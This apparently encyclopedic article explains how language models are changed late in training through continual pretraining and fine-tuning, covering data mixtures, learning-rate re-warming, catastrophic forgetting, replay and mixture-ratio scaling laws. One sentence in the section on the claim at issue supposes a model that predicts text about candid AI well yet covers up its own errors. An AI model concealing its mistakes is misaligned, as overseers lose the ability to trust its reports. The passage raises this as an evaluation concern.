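# Changing a language model late in training through the data mixtures of continual pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

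## Training stages, data mixtures and the question of when to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it for a very long time on a general collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. They then do several much shorter training runs that extend it and turn it into an assistant. Because the long run costs far more than the rest, people who want a model to do something new often train a finished one further on text chosen for the purpose. The best-studied case is adding a language, such as Basque or Japanese, to a model trained mostly on English. More recently, researchers have tried to shape the behavior of AI systems in the same way, using documents that describe how such systems behave. Researchers still disagree about whether adding text late works as well as including it from the beginning.

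### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A fixed program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside the network) to slightly raise the probability it gives to the token that actually follows.

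The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss. For a text of *N* tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Here it is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

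Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which matters when a model is learning a new language. A tokenizer that splits Basque words into many small pieces creates many easy predictions, since the end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning. The perplexity per token then falls even though the model is no better at Basque. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes most of this distortion. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use bits per byte to judge small trial models in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). But the loss measures only prediction, and a model may predict Basque newspaper prose well and still answer questions in Basque badly, so most studies report test scores alongside the loss.

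### From pretraining to an assistant

Olmo 3 is a convenient example of the stages because its developers published the data and a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, for each of them. These are the stages that produce the base version with 7 billion parameters:

| Stage | Training text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining data, plus mathematics, code, question answering and instructions | 100 billion |
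| Long-context extension | Long documents, plus midtraining data | 50 billion |

All three stages compute the loss given above on every token in the text. They produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, a European consortium's announcement of its first model, warns that such a model has no conversational ability or refusal behaviour.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts and the desired responses. The loss has the same form as before but is computed only on the response tokens. The difference between midtraining and SFT can be small. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on another open model with 7 billion parameters, describes using instruction data in both stages. In midtraining the model learns to predict the whole exchange, including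 the user's question, while in SFT the question is only context for the reply.

SFT uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a successor to Olmo 3, lists 3.4 billion tokens for the SFT of its ordinary chat model and 45.4 billion for that of Olmo 3's reasoning model. Both totals include the prompts, so the model learns from fewer tokens than that. Preference training comes next. Developers supply pairs of responses, and training makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model generates its own answers, and a reward determines which kinds of answer become more likely. The reward might be for a correct mathematical result or for code that passes its tests.

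Developers choose how long each training stage is relative to the others. Midtraining is under 2% of the length of pretraining in Olmo 3 and about 14% in ZGCM-1. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a suite of five small models that each get 100 billion tokens of midtraining, while pretraining ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Midtraining is therefore nearly a quarter as long as pretraining for the smallest model and about 2% as long for the largest.

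### Data mixtures

A data mixture is the share of training tokens drawn from each source. The mixture ratio is the share that comes from the new language, domain or behaviour. Suppose a team takes an English model and trains it on a further 10 billion tokens, 80% Basque and 20% English. The mixture ratio is 80%, and the run contains 8 billion Basque tokens and 2 billion English ones. The training program shuffles the two together, so that every batch of text has roughly these proportions, and the loss that it reduces is a weighted average:

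$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{Basque}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{English}}$$

Each adjustment of the parameters is thus a compromise in which Basque weighs four times as much as English.

The ratio doesn't determine how much Basque the run contains, how often the text repeats, or what share of the model's total training it makes up. At 80% Basque, a run of 10 billion tokens contains 8 billion tokens of Basque, and a run of 100 billion contains 80 billion. If the team has only 2 billion tokens of distinct Basque text, it must go through that text four times to reach 8 billion. After a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's, those 8 billion tokens make up about 0.13% of everything the model has trained on. If the team had been involved from the start, it could have spread the same 8 billion tokens through the original corpus, at about 0.13% of every batch. Both plans use the same Basque text in the same amount, but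 the late plan concentrates it at the end of training.

Real mixtures contain more kinds of data. In ZGCM-1's midtraining, code and mathematics each make up close to a fifth of the tokens throughout. The developers also mix pretraining data back in, a practice called replay, and the share of this data falls from 13% to 9%.

A distribution shift is the difference between the data of one training stage and the data of the next. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) treat a move from one English web corpus to another as a weak shift and a move from English to German as a stronger one. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) estimate the distance between two corpora by comparing how often each token occurs in them. This measure is crude because it ignores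 word order, but it takes little compute and needs no trained model.

### Where midtraining ends and continual pretraining begins

Continual pretraining (CPT), also called continued pretraining, is further next-token training of a pretrained model on a new mixture. Midtraining is very nearly the same thing, and researchers have not agreed on a boundary between the two.

*OctoThinker* (2025), a study of midtraining as preparation for reinforcement learning, notes that midtraining has no accepted definition and proposes defining it as a stage that uses an amount of data and computation between those of pretraining and post-training. It lists adding a language among the aims of midtraining, so the term would cover much of what others call CPT. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by their data. Midtraining keeps some general pretraining data in the mixture, and continued pretraining is the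 limiting case with none. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) adds a technical criterion, that continued pretraining disregards the original optimizer states, which are the running statistics the training algorithm keeps about its past adjustments. Unlike Liu and colleagues, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, classifies training on new-language text mixed with old data as continual pretraining, and Ibrahim and colleagues use the term in the same way. *ZGCM-1* removes the distinction by defining midtraining as "capability-oriented continued pre-training".

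Model builders also use the label CPT loosely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) applies it to a broad English and Indic phase of about 974 billion tokens, a phase of 195 billion tokens on higher-quality text, and a long-document phase of 100 billion tokens. Ai2 would probably call the last two midtraining and long-context extension. The number of tokens doesn't distinguish continued pretraining from pretraining either. The swiss-ai model card for *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes 4 trillion tokens of continued pretraining on top of an existing model, almost as many as in ZGCM-1's entire pretraining.

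The name seems to depend on who does the training. Developers finishing their own model call the stage midtraining, while a team that starts from someone else's finished model calls much the same procedure CPT. The broad sense of CPT, with or without general data, is safer for comparing studies. The narrow sense, which excludes general data, can mislead. Liu and colleagues use it, so their comparison of midtraining with continued pretraining is a comparison of training with and without general data.

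### The learning rate

The learning rate schedule makes a finished model awkward to change. At each step, training uses the gradient of the loss to move the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that move, and developers vary it over the run according to a schedule.

The schedule starts with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, usually within the first 0.1% to 0.5% of steps. In the common cosine schedule the rate then declines along half a cosine wave. Ibrahim and colleagues give the formula, in which the decline starts at step *a* and ends at step *b*:

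$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-a}{b-a}\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 at step *a*, where the learning rate is at its maximum, and −1 at step *b*, where the rate is at its minimum, typically a tenth of the peak. The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, called decay, annealing or cooldown. The high rate makes fast progress early in training, and lowering it later helps the model converge. Developers often save their best data for this final phase, and in many recipes "midtraining" refers to it.

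For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the learning rate rises to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps, then falls to 0.00003 by the end of pretraining. Midtraining restarts it at about 0.0002 and lowers it linearly to zero, and long-context extension repeats this decline after a short warm-up. Anyone who downloads the finished model therefore gets parameters that were barely changing by the end of training.

At such a small learning rate, new text hardly changes the model. Raising the rate lets the model learn more from the new text, but it also changes parameters that its old abilities depend on. Ibrahim and colleagues start from the hypothesis that one must raise the rate and then lower it again. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes doing this with checkpoints that had completed their cooldown. The rate rose from zero to its peak over 4.2 billion tokens, stayed there for two stages and fell to a tenth of the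 peak in the third. Another option is to resume from a checkpoint saved before the decay, and OpenEuroLLM has published one for Prelude alongside the finished version.

### The claim at issue

The case for changing a model late rests on four premises.

1. Attainment: further training on a suitable mixture can produce the new ability, at about the level of a model that had the data from the start.
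2. Retention: this training can spare the abilities that the model already had.
3. Cost: it takes no more resources than starting over with the new data included.
4. Durability: the new ability survives the training that comes afterwards.

If all four conditions hold for the same run, nobody needs to put the data into the original pretraining. But meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A higher share of Basque should help attainment, but it leaves less room for the English that protects retention. Adding English without removing Basque makes the run longer and more expensive.

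The premises also need a standard of comparison. Requiring only that a model be better at Basque than it was before is a weak standard. Ibrahim and colleagues set a stronger one by asking whether continual pretraining can match a model trained from random parameters on the old and new data together.

Whether intervening late saves money also depends on the developer's situation. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 44 days on 512 and later 1,024 processors, while midtraining took about a day and a half. A team that can download such a model for free will almost certainly spend less by training it further than by pretraining a new one. For a developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway, adding some text to the corpus costs very little, and a late training run is the extra expense.

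It is easy to overlook whether the effects of CPT will last. A CPT run on Basque produces a base model, which may then go through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each of these stages changes the parameters again for purposes unrelated to Basque.

The opposing claim is that the data must be in the original pretraining. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the company Zyphra, cites earlier work suggesting that long worked-out reasoning in pretraining and midtraining brings gains that later fine-tuning does not recover. Zyphra therefore included such text in every phase of training. Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation, a "plasticity window" during which the model's internal representations are still malleable, and after which a larger share of new data cannot make up for adding it late.

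The strong version of this opposition is that no practical amount of late training will produce the ability. The weak version is that late training will produce it, but will take more resources or give a less reliable result. A team that cannot afford to pretrain a model can accept the weak version and carry on as before, but even that version gives a developer planning the next corpus a reason to act early.

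The answer probably differs with what a developer wants to add. A language such as Basque has a great many regularities to learn, but much of what a model can express in English may carry over to it, and loss on unseen text gives at least a rough measure of progress. A body of facts, such as a year's news, is narrower, and any single fact may appear only a few times. The base model may already have most of a skill such as multi-step arithmetic, in which case late training that appears to create the skill has only brought it out. A disposition, such as readiness to admit mistakes, is harder to test than any of these, because a model might predict documents about candid AI systems very well and still cover up its own errors. Durability is also a greater concern for a disposition than for grammar, because later post-training acts directly on conduct.

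## Forgetting, and why old data is mixed back in

An English model that is trained further on only German becomes good at German but much worse at English. Researchers call this decline forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe, and usually measure it as the rise in the model's loss on unseen text of the old kind. The usual defence is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new run.

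### How new training damages old abilities

A language model has no separate compartment for English. The same parameters process every language, so a change that improves German also alters how the model handles English. For one small step of plain gradient descent, the effect on the old loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where *η* is the learning rate and the two *g*'s are the gradients of the loss on old and new text. If their dot product is positive, a step that improves German improves English too. If it is negative, the step makes English worse. Nothing in a German-only run corrects the damage, because the training program never computes the English gradient.

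Raising the learning rate again to resume training can increase a model's loss on its old data, even when the data doesn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on a model of 405 million parameters that had finished training on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. They raised the rate tenfold, back to its original peak, and continued training on the Pile. The loss on unseen Pile text rose by 0.1 before it began to recover. When they used the same schedule to train on a different English corpus, SlimPajama, the loss on Pile text rose by 0.35. Somewhat under a third of this initial increase therefore occurred without any new kind of data.

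Training on a new language causes more forgetting than training on a new subject, and *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) offers an explanation. Each token in the vocabulary has an output embedding, a row of parameters that determines how strongly the model predicts that token. Each training example raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their probability. In Korean text, a common English word is almost never the correct token, so its embedding receives a long series of tiny gradients in one direction. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which turns tiny but consistent gradients into full-sized steps.

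To test this, Han and colleagues froze one group of parameters at a time while training on Korean. Freezing the output parameters with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. They also found that a 410-million-parameter model's loss on old text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The three rank in the same order by the share of old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new corpus, at 34%, 56% and 63%. A team can compute this share before training, but it only indicates the order of forgetting, not the amount. Korean's share is close to code's, yet Korean raised the loss about eight times as much. These runs used 40 million tokens, far fewer than is typical in continual pretraining.

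A model also needs spare capacity to learn new material without forgetting the old. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained very small models for different lengths of time and then trained them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter, between these extremes, so it is hard to say how close a model like it is to the limit of its capacity.

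### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

The standard remedy has three parts. The team raises the learning rate again (re-warming), lowers it over the run (re-decaying) and replays old data throughout. Replay adds the missing gradient. If a fraction *r* of each batch is old text, the approximation above becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-r)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + r\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right]$$

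The second term in the brackets is never negative, so replay always pushes the old loss down. This term also tends to grow as the model drifts from its old solution, because the old text then produces larger gradients. This is probably why a small share of replay substantially reduces forgetting.

The historical basis for the recipe is the 2024 study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They started from models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and continued with either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. The total was fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. The standard of comparison was a model trained from scratch on the old and new data together. These are the final losses for German at 405 million parameters:

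| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, then German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% replay | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Both from scratch, 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, a perplexity of about 9. Without replay, the perplexity rose to 35. A model trained from scratch on German alone had a Pile loss of 3.97, so the continued model had lost over three quarters of its advantage from pretraining. Using 1% replay prevented about half of this forgetting, with almost no decline in German performance. With 25% replay, the average loss on the Pile and German matched that of full retraining, and training took 200 billion further tokens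 instead of 500 billion.

The averages are equal, but the model with 25% replay is slightly worse on the Pile than the retrained model and better at German, even though it saw 50 billion fewer German tokens. This is because late training favours the data seen last. The average is also only a rough measure. The tokenizer was built on the Pile and probably splits German into many easily guessed pieces, so a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same in both columns.

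For the milder shift to SlimPajama, 5% replay was enough to bring the average loss within 0.02 of full retraining, at both 405 million and 10 billion parameters. On English tests, the larger continued model averaged 47.7 and the retrained one 48.0. But on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the continued model scored 28.8, not far above guessing, while the retrained one scored 37.8. Each model was trained only once, so some of this gap may be chance, but models with nearly equal losses can still differ in ability. The 10-billion-parameter experiment did not include German, and the small models scored near chance on most German tests, so the claim that continual pretraining matches retraining on a new language rests mainly on loss.

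Ibrahim and colleagues used these runs to recommend 5% replay by default, with as little as 1% for a weak shift and more for a strong one. These figures are for runs of 100 billion tokens or more. Leaving English out of the mixture entirely can also make a model lose its in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt.

Re-warming the learning rate doesn't always help. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) continued training a 15-billion-parameter model that had already seen 8 trillion tokens. Higher peak rates and new warm-ups lowered its test scores, so they started from the low rate at which pretraining had ended and decayed it to a hundredth of that. They began with a mixture close to the old one. When the rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value, they switched to a second mixture with question-and-answer data and more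 text on the model's weak subjects. After 300 billion tokens, the average score had risen from 48.9 to 56.1, about 9% higher than the 51.5 reached by continuing with the old mixture. Using the second mixture from the start gave 52.8.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their data differed in how much was new to the model. Nearly all of Parmar and colleagues' data came from the original corpus, and the only new source held 2.8 billion tokens. Their model had little wholly unfamiliar material to learn, so a high learning rate disrupted it for little benefit. A model that has to learn German from 200 billion tokens needs a higher learning rate.

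### What replay costs

The cost of replay depends on whether it replaces new data or comes on top of it. Suppose a team has 200 million tokens of Basque and wants a replay fraction *r* of 0.2. If it keeps all of its Basque, that text makes up the other 80% of the run, and the total is

$$\frac{200\text{ million}}{1-0.2} = 250\text{ million tokens}$$

of which 50 million are replay. In general, training takes 1/(1−*r*) times as many steps. A quarter of replay multiplies the length of the run by 1.33, a half doubles it, and three quarters quadruple it. If the team instead fixes the total at 200 million, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their larger budgets, 20% replay leaves room for only 160 million tokens of Basque.

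Replaying old data on top of new data takes extra computation, which could instead go to training a bigger model. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) compared these two options in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-type models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each, and replayed earlier languages at 0%, 25% or 50% on top of the new data. A 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay ended with about the same loss over all three languages as a model nearly twice its size without replay. The smaller model also takes less computation to run after training. Across the sizes they tested, 25% replay was a better use of computation than more parameters, but going from 25% to 50% was not.

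Abbes and colleagues also tested gradient alignment, which tries to make the gradients of different batches agree so that learning from one batch does less harm to the rest. Their method, Reptile, is simple. Every 500 batches, it takes the distance that the parameters have moved since the last such update and keeps only a tenth of it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{earlier}} + 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{now}}-\theta_{\text{earlier}})$$

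For small learning rates, this approximately rewards positive dot products between the gradients of successive batches. It adds almost no computation, whereas replay requires a full gradient computation for every old token.

Reptile alone could not replace replay, and models trained with it forgot severely when the researchers extended the sequence to Arabic and Japanese. Combining Reptile with 50% replay led to the least forgetting at every model size. On an average of three English tests, the 560-million-parameter model scored 66.4 with 25% replay, 65.4 with Reptile and 67.5 with both, compared with 67.3 for a model trained on all three languages together. Those gaps are small, and the 1-billion-parameter models showed no substantial gain from the combination. At 6 billion parameters, the combined method scored 77.1 and joint training only 72.6, a result the researchers call unexpected.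 Because the tests are in English, they provide little evidence about French or German, for which the evidence is again the loss.

### Replay can improve the new ability itself

Replay helps protect old abilities but can weaken the new one. In the German runs above, the German loss rose from 1.11 without replay to 1.22 with 50% replay. But when new data is scarce, replay can improve the new ability as well, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*.

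Kotha and Liang trained models of 150 million parameters on a total of 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target data, meaning data of the kind they wanted the model to learn. The general text came from C4, a web corpus, and the target data covered mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) and instruction following (Flan). The ordinary recipe trained on C4 first and then on the target data, which the models could see up to 64 times before overfitting. Replay mixed fresh C4 text into the second stage and shortened the first by the same amount, so both recipes had the same number of steps. Replay beat the ordinary recipe even though Kotha and Liang had tuned the latter's learning rate and number of repetitions.

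They report results as data efficiency, which converts differences in loss into amounts of data. They trained models by a fixed reference recipe on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve to the losses:

$$\hat L_{\text{ref}}(D)=aD^{b}+c$$

Reading this curve backwards gives the number of target tokens *D* that the reference recipe would need to reach any given loss. The data efficiency of recipe 2 relative to recipe 1 is the ratio of these numbers:

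$$E=\frac{\hat L_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(L_2)}{\hat L_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(L_1)}$$

An efficiency of 1.87 means the ordinary recipe would need about 7.5 million target tokens to match what replay achieves with 4 million. The figure compares only the amount of target data used, not model quality or training speed.

They then repeated the experiment as midtraining, with one continuous learning rate schedule whose sharp final decay coincides with the target data. They also allowed some of the target data in the first stage and searched for the best split between the stages. The first column of results below is relative to fine-tuning without replay, and the other two are relative to midtraining without replay.

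| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Midtraining with replay | Midtraining, best division between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Replay helped most when the first stage contained no target data. When three quarters of the code was already in the first stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. For Flan and FineMath, replay did not fully replace early exposure, as the last column shows.

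For mathematics and code, switching from fine-tuning to midtraining mattered more than replay or the division between stages. Even without replay, midtraining was 6.4 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning for FineMath and 9.9 times for StarCoder. For Flan the factor was 2.8, less than the gain from the best division. Kotha and Liang suspect that fine-tuning does worse because it resets the optimizer and re-warms the learning rate after it has fully decayed. They ask developers to release checkpoints from before the decay, as OpenEuroLLM did with Prelude.

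Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying general web text helps a model learn mathematics. First, the loss jumps in the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. Second, replay may prevent overfitting. In a toy linear regression, they fitted a model to a large old dataset and then to a few noisy new points, and mixing old points back in reduced the error. Weight decay, the usual way of restraining parameters, didn't give language models the same benefit. Neither explanation is established, but both fit the finding that replay helps most when the new data is scarce and unfamiliar.

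Kotha and Liang also tested replay in two settings closer to practice, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recorded demonstrations of people using websites. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. They then trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying English-heavy web text raised its accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%, and a range of replay fractions gave some benefit.

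The Basque gain is small, and some of it could come from additional training steps. Replay lengthened this run by a factor of 1/(1−*r*), whereas the small-model comparison kept the total number of steps equal. Still, a team with very little Basque text need not assume that adding English text will make the model's Basque worse.

### Replay without the original data

Replay is easy for a developer who still has the original corpus. Outsiders usually have to guess what was in it, because most companies that release a model's parameters keep its training data secret. Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama as a stand-in for Llama's unpublished data in the Basque test, and they used public instruction datasets for the web test.

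Replaying a poor guess at a model's original pretraining data can increase forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed pretraining data from Olmo 3. When they trained on this text with the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than it did without replay. A likely reason is that the model had to learn the unfamiliar Olmo 3 distribution as well as the Verilog data.

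The same text worked when Marek and colleagues changed the loss. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the trained model for departing from its predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{trained}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model then only has to keep predicting the substitute text as it did before, rather than learn it. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

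The model can also generate the replay text itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, the Llama model produced passages resembling medical abstracts, fairy tales and Python programs, although it had already been through post-training. With the same penalty, replaying these samples worked as well as replaying the Olmo 3 text. Secrecy about the original training data is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears, but nearly all of the study's other experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters.

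Changing the optimizer can reduce forgetting without any old text. Han and colleagues raised a small constant in Adam, for the output embeddings only, so that tiny gradients no longer produced full-sized steps. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and did not impair learning of the new data. In the eighth setting, the learning rate was so high that the model collapsed. Combining the change with replay removed 80% of the forgetting in a small Qwen model learning Korean.

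### Freezing the old weights

A more drastic defence is to keep the old parameters unchanged and train additional ones on the new language. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-LPR*, did this to Qwen-1.5-1.8B, which was good at English, Chinese and Spanish and poor at Greek, Hungarian and Turkish. In each layer they made five copies of the feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes each token separately. The original block and its copies are called experts, and a small component called a router picks two of the six for each token.

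Training had two stages. The first trained the new experts and the router on 8 billion tokens of each new language, with every original parameter frozen. The second trained only the router, on a mixture of old and new languages, with an extra loss that pushed tokens of the old languages towards the original expert. The old-language text totalled 138 million tokens, under 1% of the amount in the first stage.

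The average score in the new languages rose from 34.4 to 45.1, compared with 41.1 when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of the ordinary model on the same data. In the old languages the model kept 96.6% of its original score, compared with 92.1% for the fully fine-tuned model. Without the second stage, the score in the old languages fell from 54.0 to 47.1, although the original parameters were unchanged, because a router that had not been trained on English sent English tokens to the wrong experts. Freezing the weights therefore preserves the model's knowledge but not necessarily its use of that knowledge, and a little replay is still necessary. The protection extended to French and Portuguese, which were absent from the second stage.

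The new model has 5.8 billion parameters instead of 1.8 billion and uses 2.6 billion of them for each token, so it needs more memory and computation. The fully fine-tuned model was also trained with the same small amount of replay, far below the 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues chose for German. The experiment shows that new experts make a small amount of replay more effective, but not whether they would beat an ordinary model trained with much more replay.

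## How the mixture ratio is chosen

Many teams choose the ratio of new text to old from experience. *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2024), which adds Chinese to Llama 3, uses two parts Chinese to eight parts English because that ratio had worked for an earlier model. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) searched for a ratio on medical data, settled on about 10% new text and 90% old, and used it in all its other experiments. A full search needs a training run for each ratio tried, so since 2024 researchers have tried to predict the best ratio from a few small runs.

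They usually treat the choice as a constrained problem. If *R* is the share of new text in the run, the team wants to

$$\min_R\; L_{\text{new}}(R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{gen}}(R)\le L_{\text{gen}}^{0}+\epsilon$$

Here *L*<sub>new</sub> and *L*<sub>gen</sub> are the losses on unseen new and general text at the end of the run, and the superscript 0 marks the general loss before the run. The first half of the problem is attainment and the second is retention. The tolerance *ε* is the amount of forgetting the team will accept. Experiments cannot determine it, and the chosen ratio depends heavily on it.

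### The critical mixture ratio

In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) set the tolerance at 0.05, which allows perplexity on general text to rise by about 5%. They observed that the general loss rises at the start of continual pretraining and later falls, and that a higher share of new text delays the fall. They therefore call a ratio feasible if, by the end of training, the general loss is within the tolerance and has essentially stopped rising. The critical mixture ratio (CMR) is the highest feasible share of new text.

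Gu and colleagues pretrained four Llama-type models from scratch on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then trained each one for another 20 billion tokens on mixtures of general and financial text, with financial shares such as an eighth, a quarter, a third and a half. For each model they fitted a power law to the final losses:

$$L(R)=aR^{s}+b$$

The coefficient *a* sets the size of the ratio's effect, the exponent *s* sets how that effect is spread over the range of ratios, and *b* is a constant. All three have separate values for the general loss and the financial loss. The fitted financial loss falls as *R* grows, while the general loss is almost flat at low ratios and then climbs. Predictions at ratios that Gu and colleagues left out of the fit were within 0.05% of the measured loss. A second set of curves describes how both losses change with the number of training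 tokens, and the two sets together give a CMR for any length of run.

These are the predictions for 20 billion tokens, along with the amount of pretraining each model had received for its size:

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | CMR for finance | Financial tokens in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 435 | 29.8% | 6.0 billion |
| 940 million | 213 | 34.9% | 7.0 billion |
| 1.6 billion | 125 | 41.4% | 8.3 billion |
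| 3.1 billion | 65 | 47.8% | 9.6 billion |

The smallest model can train on about 6 billion tokens of financial text if it also trains on 14 billion tokens of general text. For academic papers, the same model's CMR is 36.7%, or 7.3 billion tokens. Academic papers made up about a tenth of the pretraining corpus, and financial text made up less. A plausible explanation is that when new text resembles the old, its gradients align with those of the old text more often, so each new token does less damage. However, a comparison of two domains is weak evidence for a general rule.

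Gu and colleagues attribute the rise with model size to capacity, since a larger model can absorb new knowledge while overwriting less of the old. But all four models saw the same 200 billion tokens, so the largest had far fewer tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues' experiments with Spanish suggest that a lightly trained model has more room to learn without forgetting, which could explain part of the trend. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had nearly twice as many pretraining tokens per parameter as even the smallest model here, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from the table and give it a mixture that is more than half new.

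The CMR also rises with the length of the run, and Gu and colleagues speculate that it would approach 100% with unlimited tokens. Results from Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt this. They found that the losses of a continually trained model drift towards those of a model trained from scratch on the new mixture alone. If the original model's general loss is already lower than the from-scratch model could ever reach, it will not return to its starting value, however long the run. This is likely when the original model is thoroughly pretrained and the new domain is distant, and more training then tends to raise the general loss.

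### The D-CPT Law

Gu and colleagues fitted each model size separately, so their curves cannot give the CMR of a large model from runs on small ones. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, put the model size into the formula:

$$L(N,D,r)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the run, and *r* is the share of those tokens that come from the kind of text whose loss the formula predicts, such as chemistry text or general text. The other nine symbols are fitted constants. *E* is a floor on the loss, the second term shrinks as the model grows, the third shrinks as the run gets longer, and the last shrinks as the share rises. The factor *r*<sup>*η*</sup> makes extra tokens more useful when more of them are relevant. *ε* only keeps the last term finite when the share is zero.

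Que and colleagues fitted the law to Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, using six domains and nine mixture ratios from 0% to 100%. It explained over 97% of the variation in loss. In one test, they used the law to choose a mixture of chemistry and general text for training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, with the general loss allowed to rise by at most 3%. The chosen mixture was 92.4% chemistry, with a predicted general loss of 2.9458. The measured loss was 2.9445, just inside the limit of 2.946.

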